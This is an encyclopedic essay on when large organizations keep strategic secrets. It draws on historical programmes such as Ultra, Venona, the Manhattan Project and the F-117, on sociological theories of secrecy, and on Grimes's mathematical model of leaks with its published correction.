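# Conditions under which large organizations keep strategic secrets

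## What it means for a large organization to keep a strategic secret

A strategic secret is information that gives a state or company an advantage over a rival for as long as the rival lacks it. Examples include the fact that codebreakers can read an enemy's messages, the shape of an aircraft, and the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A few friends can keep a secret because they trust each other, but an aircraft factory or codebreaking service has to share at least part of its secret with thousands of people, most of them strangers to one another, to do its work. Some organizations of that size have kept such secrets for decades and others have lost them within months. The reasons now matter to companies and governments that build advanced AI.

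Much of the evidence comes from four government programmes. Ultra was the British-led reading of German ciphers in the Second World War, including those of the Enigma machine. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in the same war. Venona was the American effort, from 1943 to 1980, to decrypt Soviet intelligence telegrams to and from Moscow. The F-117 Nighthawk was a "stealth" aircraft of the 1980s that radar could barely detect.

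Concealment gains an organization time. In *Selective Disclosure*, a study of when states should hide or reveal new weapons, Mahnken (2020) describes a classified programme as a way to delay a rival's response and treats every capability as having a shelf life. A secret that comes out after twenty years may therefore still have succeeded, depending on who didn't know it in the meantime and what its owner did with the delay.

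### What there is to hide

An organization can hide four things about a project: that it exists, what it can do, how it works, and the object or data itself.

Existence is the hardest to hide for long, but governments have done it. TACIT BLUE, an experimental American stealth aircraft, flew 135 missions between 1982 and 1985, and the government acknowledged the programme only in 1996. Executive Order 13526, the White House's December 2009 order on classified information, lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that it has certain records if it has classified the fact that they exist. Theorists call a secret deep when outsiders do not know that it exists, and shallow when they know that someone is withholding something.

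More often, an organization acknowledges a project but keeps the rest secret. The US Air Force developed its B-1 bomber openly, so Soviet planners could follow it from the start, but a rival in that position may still lack the details it needs for countermeasures. An organization can also lose control of a product while keeping secret how it was made. Someone who copies an AI company's model weights, the numbers that make up the model, can run the model without learning how the company trained it.

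The four do not matter equally in every case. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, use the term "clandestine capability" for one that loses most of its value once the enemy knows of it, usually because the enemy can then fix the weakness it exploits. Ultra was such a capability. If German commanders had learned that their ciphers were being broken, they could have changed them, so the programme's existence was nearly the whole secret. Stealth aircraft depended less on secrecy. A 1985 American intelligence estimate, summarized by Mahnken, concluded that the Soviets knew of the plans for the aircraft but that their air defences would remain vulnerable for at least another decade.

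### From whom, and for how long

A secret's audience is the party its owner keeps it from, such as an enemy, an ally, a competitor, a legislature or the public. The claim that a secret was kept has a clear meaning only if it specifies the audience and the period.

Whether an organization has kept a secret depends on whom it is keeping it from. Venona, the US effort to decrypt Soviet intelligence messages, began in 1943. According to the US National Security Agency's *Venona Story* (2019), the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had picked up some limited information about it during 1944. British analysts were working on it full-time by 1948, at American invitation, but the CIA received its official briefing only in 1953. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) records that the director of the CIA released the first translations to the public in July 1995. The United States kept the effort secret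 from Moscow for a year or two at most, but officially kept it from its own citizens for 52 years.

| Programme | Rival | Ally or second rival | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | Germany: kept to the end of the war | Soviet Union: lost in part, to a spy | Kept until the 1970s |
| F-117 | Soviet Union: stealth research known from 1975, precise design kept through the 1980s | Serbia: wreckage lost in 1999 | Stealth research known from 1975, the aircraft officially secret until November 1988 |
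| Manhattan Project | Germany: kept to the end of the war | Soviet Union: lost during the war, to spies | Kept until August 1945 |
| Venona | Soviet Union: lost early, to spies | Britain: told by the owner | Officially secret until July 1995 |

Every row holds at least one success and at least one failure, counting the F-117's wreckage as a failure. The F-117's verdict is the most open to dispute, because it depends on how much detail a rival must learn before the secret counts as lost. Mahnken holds that the United States denied the Soviets precise information about stealth. But The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* quotes a CIA memo of August 1988 as judging that the Soviets "likely have a good understanding of U.S. stealth programs". Both can be right, since a rival may understand a programme well and still be unable to build or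 track the aircraft.

To measure how long a secret lasts, Mahnken identifies five events that any programme passes through: its start, unveiling, deployment, use in combat, and compromise, when an adversary learns in detail what it can do. The secret ends for the public at unveiling but for the rival at compromise, and either can come first. Serbian forces recovered wreckage of an F-117 about ten years after the Pentagon had presented the aircraft to the press. With Venona, the rival knew half a century before the public did.

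### Who holds the secret

A holder is a person who knows enough of a secret to give it away. An insider is anyone with authorized access, whether as employee, contractor or partner. Some people are only one of these. A machinist may spend years on one part of an aircraft without knowing what the aircraft is for, while an engineer's husband may know exactly, with no authorization at all. The number of people on the payroll is therefore a poor guide to the number of holders. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022), a philosopher's critique of the idea that somebody always talks, makes the same point, which Hagen takes from his colleague M Dentith, that an undertaking may look big although only a few of the people in it know its full extent or aim.

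Compartmentation means dividing a secret so that each holder knows only the part their work requires. The related need-to-know rule means that rank or clearance alone does not give access; the person's task must require it. A 2009 White House order set three conditions for access to classified information: an agency must have found the person eligible, the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person must need the specific information for an authorized government task. For exceptionally vulnerable information, the order also provides for special access programmes, which add controls beyond those normal for the same level of classification and should ordinarily admit only a "reasonably small" number of people.

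### How secrets get out

A leak is an unauthorized disclosure, careless or deliberate, by a holder to the press, the public or an acquaintance. The White House order makes American officials and contractors liable to sanctions for both kinds. Many leaks probably do no harm. Hagen points out that a secret told to a friend or a lover may go no further. The dangerous leaks are those that reach a rival who is listening. Within a year of the first concept studies, Soviet officials learned from the American press that American stealth research existed.

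Espionage is the covert transfer of a secret to a rival, usually by or through one of its holders. Two cases involved the B-2, a stealth bomber of the same period. In 1981 the FBI discovered that an engineer at Hughes had sold the Soviets information on the bomber's radar, and three years later it arrested an engineer at Northrop on a charge of trying to sell them more. An owner can read about a leak in the newspaper, but may never discover espionage and so may go on believing that the secret is safe.

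A rival can also steal a secret without an insider's help, by interception, burglary or computer intrusion. Germany lost secrets this way to Ultra, and the Soviet Union to Venona. Even then, the victim's own habits can make the theft possible. The Soviets encrypted their telegrams with one-time pads, sheets of random numbers that make a message unbreakable if no sheet is used twice. The NSA history attributes the American success to a Soviet production centre that apparently reused some sheets.

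Then there is inference, where the rival reasons from signs that the owner cannot or does not hide, such as budgets, buildings, hiring, test flights and technical articles. When Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, announced in August 1980 that the country was developing stealth, one consideration was that the F-117 would soon need budgets too large to conceal. Soviet readers were meanwhile getting a good deal from the trade press. The National Interest reports the CIA's finding that a single aviation journalist, Bill Sweetman, accounted for 40 percent of the references to Western press reports in Soviet writing on stealth. (This case sits on the border with leaks, since some of what journalists print comes from holders.)

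A rival can discover a secret independently, without any access to its owner. Stealth is an odd case because the underlying theory came from a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev. Americans found it in a long technical paper published in Moscow in 1966, according to The Moscow Times' *Soviet scientist unlocked the secret of stealth*. In *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction*, CIA analysts later judged from the open literature that Soviet scientists understood the theory about as well as Americans did, although their practical results fell short of the best American work. The analysts also expected American attention to stealth to spur Soviet application of it. Rivals can make a discovery sooner when they learn that it is possible or that the owner thinks it worth the money.

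Lastly, the owner may deliberately reveal the secret in a speech, at a parade or through a planted story. Green and Long argue that a state gains political advantage by revealing a hidden capability but risks making it less useful in war. They find that states are more willing to reveal a capability when the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt. People within the organization that owns the secret may also disagree about revealing it. Brown made his announcement during an election season, partly to deflect criticism of the B-1 bomber's cancellation, and it shocked the managers of the stealth programme.

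An organization has the most influence over leaks and espionage by insiders, because it chooses who holds the secret, how much each of them learns and how it treats them. It can make theft from outside harder. It can also suppress some visible signs, though a programme that employs thousands will always leave others. It can do almost nothing about independent discovery except avoid advertising that there is something to discover. Ministers or chief executives, rather than the people who guard the secret, often decide whether to release it deliberately.

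### What might explain success and failure

Four explanations recur, and each concerns something the secret's owner at least partly controls. The most obvious is size, meaning how many people hold the secret and for how many years. Each additional holder is another person who might talk, and each additional year gives all of them more time to do so.

Culture means the habits and loyalties that lead an organization's members to see silence as normal or disclosure as respectable. It can vary within a single programme. Mahnken describes American weapons projects in which basic researchers believe in open science, procurement officials want to advertise results to protect their funding, and security officers are employed to conceal information. Hagen cites the view of Fletcher Prouty, who handled liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, that some people are professional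 secret-keepers. Hagen warns against judging them by the looser habits of political operatives. Prouty's view is one man's testimony, and culture is generally easier to cite as an explanation than to measure.

Compartmentation should limit how much of the secret any one person can give away, but it also costs money and slows work. On the B-2 bomber, whose official priorities ranked security above performance, schedule and cost, secrecy measures added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the price. The remaining explanation is sanctions for disclosure: prison, damages, dismissal, loss of clearance and disgrace among colleagues. Sanctions can deter only people who think they will be identified.

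A fifth factor in these cases is the rival's skill and willingness to look for the secret. The Manhattan Project kept its secret from Germany but lost it to the Soviet Union, with much the same fences, rules and staff against both. Its size, culture, compartments and penalties therefore cannot explain the difference, but Soviet effort can explain a good part of it. Haynes and Klehr (2017), in *Venona*, count dozens of professional Soviet intelligence officers and hundreds of Americans in the espionage campaign against the United States from 1942. The foreword to Benson and Warner adds that Soviet services could rely on help from the Communist parties of the countries they targeted, an advantage that Germany did not have among the project's scientists. In the case of Ultra, German officers refused to believe that Enigma was vulnerable and still trusted it at the end of the war, according to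 Napoleon vs Wellington's *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?* (2020), an essay on a popular history site. An organization that keeps a secret from such a rival may look more careful than it was.

### Why the record misleads

The evidence on all five factors has a bias that further research cannot remove, because it excludes secrets that were never exposed. Hagen, building on the philosopher David Coady, uses this point against the claim that conspiracies usually fail. Working out the failure rate would require counting the successful conspiracies, which remain hidden. Hagen wants to stop critics from dismissing conspiracy theories wholesale, and some of his examples are contentious, but this step in his argument does not depend on them. It applies equally to weapons programmes and company laboratories, and the same bias affects estimates of how fast secrets fail.

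Exposure is also a poor test of failure, because many secrets need to last only until they have served their purpose. Deutsch's *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* recounts how revelations by Gustave Bertrand and F. W. Winterbotham made the Ultra story public and led to many further disclosures, but by then Germany had been defeated for nearly thirty years. Hagen grants that exposure is itself a kind of failure for a conspiracy, but answers that people who need a secret to last may design it differently from people who do not. If he is right, the short-lived secrets on record are weak evidence of how long carefully designed ones survive.

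The opposite error, counting a stolen secret as kept, gets less attention. American officials learned the extent of Soviet espionage in the Manhattan Project only after the war, when they pieced it together from old telegrams. According to the NSA history, several cover names connected with the atomic bomb remain unidentified. If the Soviets had not made a mistake in using one-time pads, much of the espionage might still be undetected. The record therefore omits thefts that were never discovered as well as secrets that were kept, and nobody can say which omission is larger.

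Governments eventually open some of their archives. But a company that has kept a valuable method from its competitors for thirty years has no reason to say so, and a competitor that quietly obtained the method has even less reason to admit it.

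## Theories of secrecy in sociology and organization studies

Most theories of why people keep secrets predate any systematic data on leaks, and they come from several disciplines. In the introduction to *Secrecy at Work*, Costas and Grey (2016) remark that secrecy in organizations has no single literature, only mentions scattered across many fields. Each theory proposes a reason people stay silent, such as pride, power, fear, friendship or money, and so implies where silence should fail.

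### Simmel on the bond and the temptation

The German sociologist Georg Simmel (1906), in *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies*, describes how people who hold a secret are drawn both to keep it and to tell it. They usually have a practical reason to keep it, and they enjoy having something that others lack. But keeping silent is a strain that confession relieves, and they can fully feel their superiority over the uninformed only when they reveal the secret, which also ends that superiority. If Simmel is right, an organization that keeps telling its staff how privileged they are to know something strengthens both the urge to keep the secret and the urge to tell it.

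Secrecy isolates people, and Simmel thinks that unconnected individuals would soon give away any secret they held. Belonging to a group counteracts the isolation, because members can find with one another the company they have to forgo with everyone else. This bond matters because it is hard to verify that someone will stay silent. Colleagues can observe a person's energy or intelligence over time, but a disclosure may come from a moment's carelessness or a passing mood, so years of discretion are weak evidence that a person will keep a secret in the future.

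Secret societies therefore train their members to keep quiet. Simmel passes over oaths and threats as obvious and spends more time on habit. A secret order in the Moluccas forbade new members to speak to anyone for weeks. The druids of Gaul kept their teachings in songs that novices had to memorize, sometimes over twenty years, and were not allowed to write down. By the time a novice knew anything worth betraying, he had long been used to keeping quiet. He also could not get the knowledge anywhere else, so he would lose it if he left the order.

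Societies with graded initiation demand a pledge of silence at the start and reveal their aims by degrees, so that untested members have little to betray. The Omladina, a Czech secret order that became known through a trial in 1893, also used cells. A leader, called a thumb, chose four "fingers". They chose another thumb, who chose four fingers of his own, and so on. Fingers knew only the members of their own cell, and only the first thumb knew all the other thumbs. This limited the damage that ordinary members could do, but the first thumb could still expose the whole leadership. If the order had 100 cells, or 500 members, a finger who confessed could name about four people, while the first thumb could name more than a hundred.

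Simmel argues that secrets are hard to keep in a small community because everyone is close to everyone else's affairs and has constant occasion to talk, while a larger society gives people more privacy. He means the size of the surrounding community, not the number of people who hold the secret, so he doesn't contradict the usual view that each extra holder adds risk. But he does suggest that the risk also depends on how often holders mix with people who are curious about their work.

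He did not expect secrets to last. A secret society offers complete but temporary protection, which suits a young movement until it is strong enough to survive in the open. This is close to Mahnken's account of weapons secrecy as a way to gain time.

Simmel's evidence consists of anecdotes about druids, Freemasons and conspirators. Members of most such groups wanted to join, whereas a worker in an arms factory may only want the wages. Hazelrigg (1969), in *A Reexamination of Simmel's "The Secret and the Secret Society"*, recast the theory as nine propositions and discussed the main earlier attempt to test it. Nobody has since tested it on a workforce of thousands in a way that would settle whether the bond Simmel describes forms among employees.

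### Weber and Shils on official secrets

Simmel's members keep quiet for the sake of a group they value, but his contemporary Max Weber thought officials do so to increase their own power. In *Economy and Society*, published after Weber's death in 1920, he argues that officials draw power from knowing what outsiders do not, and add to it by concealing their knowledge and intentions. He accepts that states have real reasons to hide things from foreign powers, as firms do from competitors. But he argues that officials extend secrecy far beyond those reasons, and that they like a poorly informed parliament because it cannot easily overrule them.

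If Weber is right, officials will keep secrets most reliably from those who can cut their budgets or take over their work, such as legislators and rival departments. They will also disclose information whenever that helps them more, as Mahnken's procurement officials do when they advertise results. The handling of Venona fits this, since British analysts joined the work years before the CIA received its official briefing. However, a sincere fear of leaks would also have delayed the CIA's briefing.

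The American sociologist Edward Shils was more interested in how the public reacts to secrecy. In *The Torment of Secrecy* (1956), written after Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against supposed Communists in government, he describes secrecy as the compulsory withholding of information, backed by penalties, and privacy as voluntary withholding that others respect. Americans, he argues, valued publicity so highly that government secrets seemed sinister to them. When they learned that spies had taken some of those secrets, their suspicion spread to people who merely had unusual opinions or friends. The British deferred more to their governing class, found its reserve normal and panicked less.

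Panics of this kind damage security because investigators stop asking whether a person handles secrets reliably and start asking whether the person conforms. They then spend their time on people who hold no secrets, while those who do hold them learn to hide anything awkward in their past, which exposes them to blackmail. Shils's comparison is weakest on Britain, where deference prevented a campaign like McCarthy's but also helped well-connected Soviet agents in the Foreign Office and the intelligence services escape suspicion for years.

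### Kinds of secret, and their effect on judgement

Whether people keep a secret willingly may depend on what kind it is. The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished several kinds in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959). A team hides a strategic secret, such as its plans or capabilities, so that an opponent cannot adapt to it. A dark secret is a fact that contradicts the image the team presents. An inside secret mainly marks its holders as members of a group. Goffman also distinguished entrusted secrets, which a person must keep because of their relation to the team, as a lawyer must keep a client's, from free secrets, which a person could reveal without damaging their own image.

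One project can produce all of these kinds of secret. The range of a new missile is a strategic secret, and the faked test results behind it are a dark one. A rule that covers both requires staff to protect the fraud as well as the missile, and someone who would never reveal the range may feel obliged to reveal the fraud. Goffman also noticed that teams exaggerate how strategic their secrets are, because knowing them is also a sign of membership. Simmel had described the same error in individuals, who assume that whatever others hide must be important.

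In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok defines secrecy as intentional concealment, without presuming that it is wrong. She worries that it shields people who plan in secret from criticism. They hear fewer objections, so they take longer to correct mistakes and become more fixed in their assumptions. Secrecy can also weaken the protection of the secret itself, because if only a few security officers may know how an organization guards it, nobody else can notice when the safeguards fail.

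### Formal and informal secrecy

Costas and Grey offer the most useful division for large organizations. They distinguish formal secrecy, which is based on law and regulation (as with trade secrets and state secrets), from informal secrecy, which is based on networks and trust. They also include public or open secrecy, in which people know something but do not discuss it.

Costas and Grey explain in their chapter on formal secrecy how law, regulation and surveillance set the boundaries around secret knowledge and the rules for sharing it. The everyday instruments are passes, oaths, locked rooms and classification stamps. These work when people who hold a secret know what the rule covers and expect the organization to notice a breach. Informal secrecy works through norms and belonging. People stay silent because talking would let colleagues down, or because members of their group do not talk.

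Informal secrecy can hold where formal secrecy is weak. A remark at the dinner table rarely leaves evidence, so the threat of punishment does little to prevent it, while loyalty to colleagues applies at home as much as at work. Rules also cannot list every revealing fact. An employee who mentions that the night shift has doubled may break no rule and still help a rival. Someone who understands and shares the purpose of the secrecy is more likely to see the danger. Grey had earlier studied Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, where formal and informal secrecy operated together.

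But informal secrecy is only as dependable as the loyalties behind it, and people are more loyal to one another than to their employers. Team members who trust one another but have lost faith in management can agree to disclose a secret. Trust also makes it easier to talk in confidence. Fan, Grey and Kärreman (2021), in *Confidential Gossip and Organization Studies*, connect research on gossip with research on secrecy and treat confidential gossip as a distinct phenomenon. An engineer who tells a secret to a trusted friend in another department may feel entirely loyal while spreading it beyond the group meant to keep it.

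People who keep a secret also need a justification they can believe, and that justification may change over time. *Legitimating Organisational Secrecy*, a study of senior managers concealing a programme of strategic change, found that their moral reasoning shifted as the disclosure date approached. People keeping a secret with no planned end have no such date to work towards.

### Recruitment and the shape of networks

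Bonnie Erickson's *Secret Societies and Social Structure* (1981) explains secrecy through relationships rather than attitudes. Erickson defines a secret society as a lasting pattern of relationships that links people in secret activities. Oliver's review of research on secret groups, *Covert networks* (2014), considers this definition among the best available. Erickson argues that when exposure is dangerous, members recruit people they already trust, such as relatives and old friends. These earlier ties therefore shape the organization more than any founder's plan does.

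Large employers can copy this only in part. They can hire friends of existing staff, but they soon run out of such candidates and have to use background checks on strangers instead. Erickson's argument also implies a danger in recruiting through friends. Friends tend to share beliefs, so if one of them is secretly loyal to a rival, the others are more likely than strangers to be loyal to it too. Oliver reports that many writers think earlier ties make covert networks resilient, but that most claims about resilience remain hypothetical. She warns against describing covert networks as if someone had designed them, since there is no evidence that members can see the whole structure or alter it.

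Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner supplied some of the missing data in *The Social Organization of Conspiracy* (1993). They studied price-fixing among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s, which involved 40 manufacturers, including General Electric and Westinghouse, and more than 20 product lines. The meetings were illegal, so participants had to coordinate with competitors while hiding from customers and prosecutors. Baker and Faulkner used archival records to reconstruct who had communicated with whom in three of the conspiracies, covering switchgear, transformers and turbines, and examined whether people's positions in the network predicted their verdicts.

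Of the three products, switchgear and transformers involved fairly routine decisions, while turbines were complex and required conspirators to exchange much more information. Theories of efficient organization predict a centralized network for the routine work and a decentralized one for the complex work. According to openscienceASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"*, Baker and Faulkner found instead that the turbine network was the most centralized, while the switchgear and transformer networks had a looser, two-tier structure that put a buffer between levels of command. They concluded that secret networks do not follow the same logic of efficiency as legal business, because the need for concealment shapes them as well.

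Being heavily involved in the conspiracy raised the chance of a guilty verdict most, followed by taking part in a decentralized conspiracy, being a top executive in the centralized one, and being a middle manager. The buffer thus seems to have protected senior people in the decentralized networks while putting those below them at greater risk. According to Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy*, the judge jailed seven executives in February 1961, gave 23 others suspended sentences and fined the firms nearly $2 million.

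All three conspiracies came to light, so this study cannot show which structures keep secrets best, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The verdicts show who was in most danger once prosecutors had begun work, not how long a network can stay hidden. Later writing on criminal networks gives reasons to expect a trade-off. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes that decentralization conceals important figures but slows the movement of resources, distorts information and makes coordination harder. Decentralization also increases the number of exchanges needed to pass anything along, and each one is another chance of detection.

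### What protection costs a firm

Price-fixers may accept clumsy coordination to stay out of prison, but a lawful firm has to compare the value of a secret with the cost of keeping it. Julia Liebeskind, a management scholar, set out that comparison in *Keeping Organizational Secrets* (1997). She considers three ways firms can protect secrets: imposing rules on what employees may say and do, arranging pay so that employees lose money by leaving (for example, by deferring part of it), and isolating employees from outsiders or from each other.

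Each of these methods has drawbacks. Someone has to monitor compliance with rules, and good candidates may refuse restrictive terms. Deferred pay must be generous enough to compete with a rival's offer. Isolation does the most harm to inventive work, because people who cannot talk to one another duplicate effort and miss chances to combine ideas. Secrecy raised the price of the B-2, and the government paid it, but a firm without such a customer would have to recover the cost of secrecy from its sales.

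Firms lose some secrets deliberately, in a sense. A firm that expects a rival to discover a method within a year may reasonably guard it lightly, and a later leak is weak evidence of incompetence. But the value of a secret is hard to estimate in advance, and a firm that has protected its secrets too little usually finds out only from a competitor's product.

### Deep secrets, tolerated leaks and overclassification

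David Pozen, an American legal scholar, developed the distinction between deep and shallow secrets in *Deep Secrecy* (2010). He treats depth as a matter of degree, determined by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A secret is very deep if only a few similar officials know of it and nobody else suspects it, and shallow if, for example, Congress knows that a programme exists and lacks only the technical details. Depth matters for accountability because outsiders cannot question something they do not suspect exists.

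Whether outsiders know that a secret exists also affects how well it survives. Simmel observed that the first discovery often destroys a society whose existence is secret, while a known society can adapt when people learn more about it. A deep secret attracts no investigators because outsiders don't know it exists, but its owner may lose most of the protection at once when they find out. A shallow secret attracts curiosity but survives partial disclosure better.

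In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), Pozen argues that the American government punishes few of the leaks it denounces partly because some real leaks make its planted stories credible. Senior officials plant stories to test ideas, send signals abroad and explain policies that they cannot openly acknowledge. These stories work only if readers cannot tell them from real leaks. If the government punished every unauthorized leak, readers would infer that any leak without a prosecution was official. The government may also punish few leakers because they are hard to identify and trials can expose more secrets.

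A commission on government secrecy chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued in its 1997 report to Congress that rules also lose force because officials classify too much. In its view, people who see secrecy stamps on trivial documents stop respecting the stamps on important ones. Justice Potter Stewart had made the same point in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, writing that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified". The commission concluded that the government would protect its real secrets better if it classified less.

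The two explanations have different implications for reform. If the commission is right, shortening the list of secrets should reduce leaks of those that remain. Pozen's explanation implies that leaking will continue as long as senior officials find it useful, however short the list is. Weber would add that officials have their own reasons to keep the list long.

### Where compartmentation and loyalty conflict

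The most important conflict for a large organization concerns compartmentation. The Omladina's cells limited what one traitor could give away, and any employer can apply the same principle. Yet Simmel also thought that people who hold a secret in isolation give it away, because nobody helps them resist the temptation. Workers who do not know what they are making cannot take pride in it or judge which details are dangerous to reveal. By Bok's argument, they also cannot notice the project's mistakes, and by Liebeskind's, they work less efficiently.

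Compartmentation reduces the damage from each disclosure, but it may increase the number of disclosures. Which effect matters more depends on the threat. Limiting access is the main defence against a committed spy, since shared purpose has little effect on someone whose loyalty lies elsewhere. Loyalty may do more to prevent disclosures caused by carelessness or resentment. An organization can also try to limit access and build loyalty together by telling everyone why the work matters but only some people how it works. This is possible for a weapon whose purpose is ordinary and whose design is secret, but it fails where the purpose itself is secret, as with codebreaking.

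### Testable predictions

- Holders who lose contact with their group, through transfer, dismissal or isolated work, should disclose more often than holders with the same knowledge who stay in it (Simmel).
- If two sites have the same rules and penalties, the one where staff feel more strongly that they belong should lose fewer secrets. The gap should be widest for talk at home, where detection is least likely (Costas and Grey).
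- Officials should guard information most closely from the bodies that control their budgets, and release favourable secrets shortly before funding decisions (Weber).
- After a famous spy case, investigations of people without access to secrets should rise faster than discoveries of actual spies (Shils).
- Staff should be readier to disclose misconduct than technical details, even when the same penalty covers both (Goffman).
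- People who spy or leak together should usually have known each other before they joined the organization (Erickson).
- Once a secret network begins to unravel, the members with the most contacts should face the greatest danger, whatever their rank (Baker and Faulkner).
- Firms should accept costly isolation only for secrets that they expect to stay valuable for years, and relax it as rivals catch up (Liebeskind).
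- Senior officials who leak should face punishment less often than junior ones who reveal equally sensitive material (Pozen).
- An agency that classifies much less should see fewer leaks of what it still classifies (the Moynihan Commission). No change would favour Pozen's explanation.
- Tighter compartments should make each disclosure less damaging. If Simmel is right about isolation, disclosures should also become more frequent, except where staff know the purpose of their work.

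## Mathematical models of how secrets fail with size and time

The sociological theories explain why some people are more likely to talk than others, but they don't give the rate at which people talk. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether 10,000 people keeping quiet for a generation is extraordinary or roughly what to expect. David Robert Grimes, a scientist at Oxford, made what is probably the best-known attempt to estimate it, as part of an argument against conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), he asked, for example, how long NASA could have hidden a faked moon landing if all its staff had known. The same mathematics applies to any secret that many people share.

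### From one holder to thousands

Grimes assumes that the people who know a secret generally try to keep it, that they leak independently of one another, and that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, exposes it. The model leaves out discovery by outsiders.

Suppose that N people hold a secret and that each has the same small chance, p, of giving it away in any one year. One holder stays silent for the year with probability 1 − p. Independent chances multiply, so all N stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them talks is therefore:

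φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes uses φ as the secret's hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a secret still held will be lost. If this rate stays the same every year, the Poisson distribution, the usual tool for counting rare independent events, gives the chance of no leak in t years as exp(−tφ). Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chance that the secret has failed by year t is whatever remains:

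L(t) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

When pN is well below 1, φ is almost exactly pN, and the chance of survival is close to exp(−pNt). The product Nt is the number of holder-years, where one holder-year is one person keeping the secret for one year. A hundred people who keep a secret for ten years therefore run the same risk as a thousand who keep it for one. The model is also memoryless, so a secret that has lasted twenty years is as likely to fail next year as a new one with the same number of holders.

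### Estimating the chance that one person talks

Grimes estimated p from three American affairs that insiders had exposed. In 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA). In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama for decades without properly treating them, until its employee Peter Buxtun brought it to public attention in 1972. In 1998, Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI laboratory where he worked.

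| Affair | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated p, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 in ten thousand |

Grimes derived these values by assuming that each secret had at least a one-half chance of having failed by the time it came out. Setting exp(−tφ) equal to one half gives φ = ln 2 / t, where ln 2 is about 0.693. For PRISM, this is 0.693 / 6, a hazard of about 12% a year, or about 4 in a million a year for each of 30,000 people.

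Grimes then used the lowest of the three values, to favor the conspirators, and calculated how many people could keep a secret with less than a 5% risk of failure. The limits were about 2,500 people for five years, 1,257 for ten, 628 for twenty and 251 for fifty. He concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable".

That conclusion depends heavily on the 5% threshold. At the same low p, a secret with 1,000 holders has a 4% chance of failing within ten years and about an 18% chance within fifty. The chance reaches 50% after about 170 years, compared with about three years at the FBI's value of p. Grimes's claim is sound for the hundreds of thousands of people in his moon-landing example, but for a programme of 1,000 it holds only if p is much higher than the value he used.

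The three affairs also do not show that bigger secrets fail sooner. PRISM and the FBI affair both lasted six years, although Grimes counts sixty times as many people for PRISM, and Tuskegee, the middle one in size, lasted longest. The model assumes that size matters. It divides each affair's hazard by the number of staff, so when two affairs last equally long, it must estimate a higher chance of leaking per person in the smaller organization. A single exposure is also weak evidence of the underlying rate. Even if Grimes had the number of holders right, the 95% confidence interval for p in each affair would run from 1/27 of his estimate to five times his estimate.

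### The error and its correction

People who know about a past event die, so Grimes also considered secrets whose number of holders falls over time. He put the current number of holders, N(t), into the formula above. In one example, 5,000 people start with the secret, their number halves every ten years, and p is 5 in a million. The chance that the secret had failed rose to 12% after 14 years and then declined.

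The curve cannot fall, because L(t) is the chance that the secret has come out by year t, and a secret that has come out stays out. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment posted on the journal's website three days after publication, compared the falling curve to dead patients coming back to life. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) explained that the curve fell because the formula calculated the risk as if the group had always been as small as it was at the end, which ignored the extra risk of the early years.

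Grimes accepted the point the same day. In March, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced tφ with the sum of the hazards at every moment up to t:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫φ(s) ds), with s running from 0 to t

For small hazards this reduces to a simple rule:

survival = exp(−p × total holder-years)

In the example with 5,000 people, the corrected chance of failure at 14 years is about 20%. It continues to rise towards 30% but never passes it, because a group that keeps halving adds only about 72,000 holder-years in total.

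Staff turnover also matters under this rule, because an employee who resigns still knows the secret. An organization that keeps 10,000 staff but replaces a tenth of them every year has about 20,000 holders after ten years, less any who have died. It has accumulated about 150,000 holder-years, compared with 100,000 if only current staff are counted.

Grimes said his conclusions stood because they relied on groups of constant size. The writer Martin Robbins objected in nmrqip's thread that they stood only because Grimes's hypothetical conspiracies were so large that they failed before deaths could matter. Robbins argued that only a standard probability curve remained once the faulty part was removed. The economist Richard Tol added that statisticians had used models with changing hazards since 1972. Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, replied that it was new in applying known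 mathematics to conspiracies, and that three estimates of p were better than none. The critics are right that the corrected model is textbook material, but that is no reason to distrust the model, whose weak part is the value of p.

The corrected model still has a smaller flaw. It uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as if it were a rate, but a chance can never exceed 1 and a rate can. With yearly figures, even the largest group would therefore take about three years to reach a 95% chance of failure. Grimes's 2016 paper gave 3.17 years for the 714,000 employees of eight drug companies. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used weekly figures and got 45 weeks for a similar list of about 887,000. Most of the difference comes from the change of unit. The problem hardly matters for groups of a few thousand at the low p,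 and using p times N as the hazard avoids it.

### Who counts as a holder, and what counts as a leak

Grimes's estimates share the usual bias towards exposed secrets. A fair estimate of p divides the number of exposures by the holder-years of all secrets, exposed or not. Grimes's three affairs make up about 350,000 holder-years, which gives roughly 9 in a million. Adding ten unexposed secrets of 300,000 holder-years each would bring the figure below 1 in a million. Grimes concedes that the bias may exist but thinks his other choices outweigh it. He also points out that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly, but Watergate was itself exposed, so citing it doesn't answer the objection.

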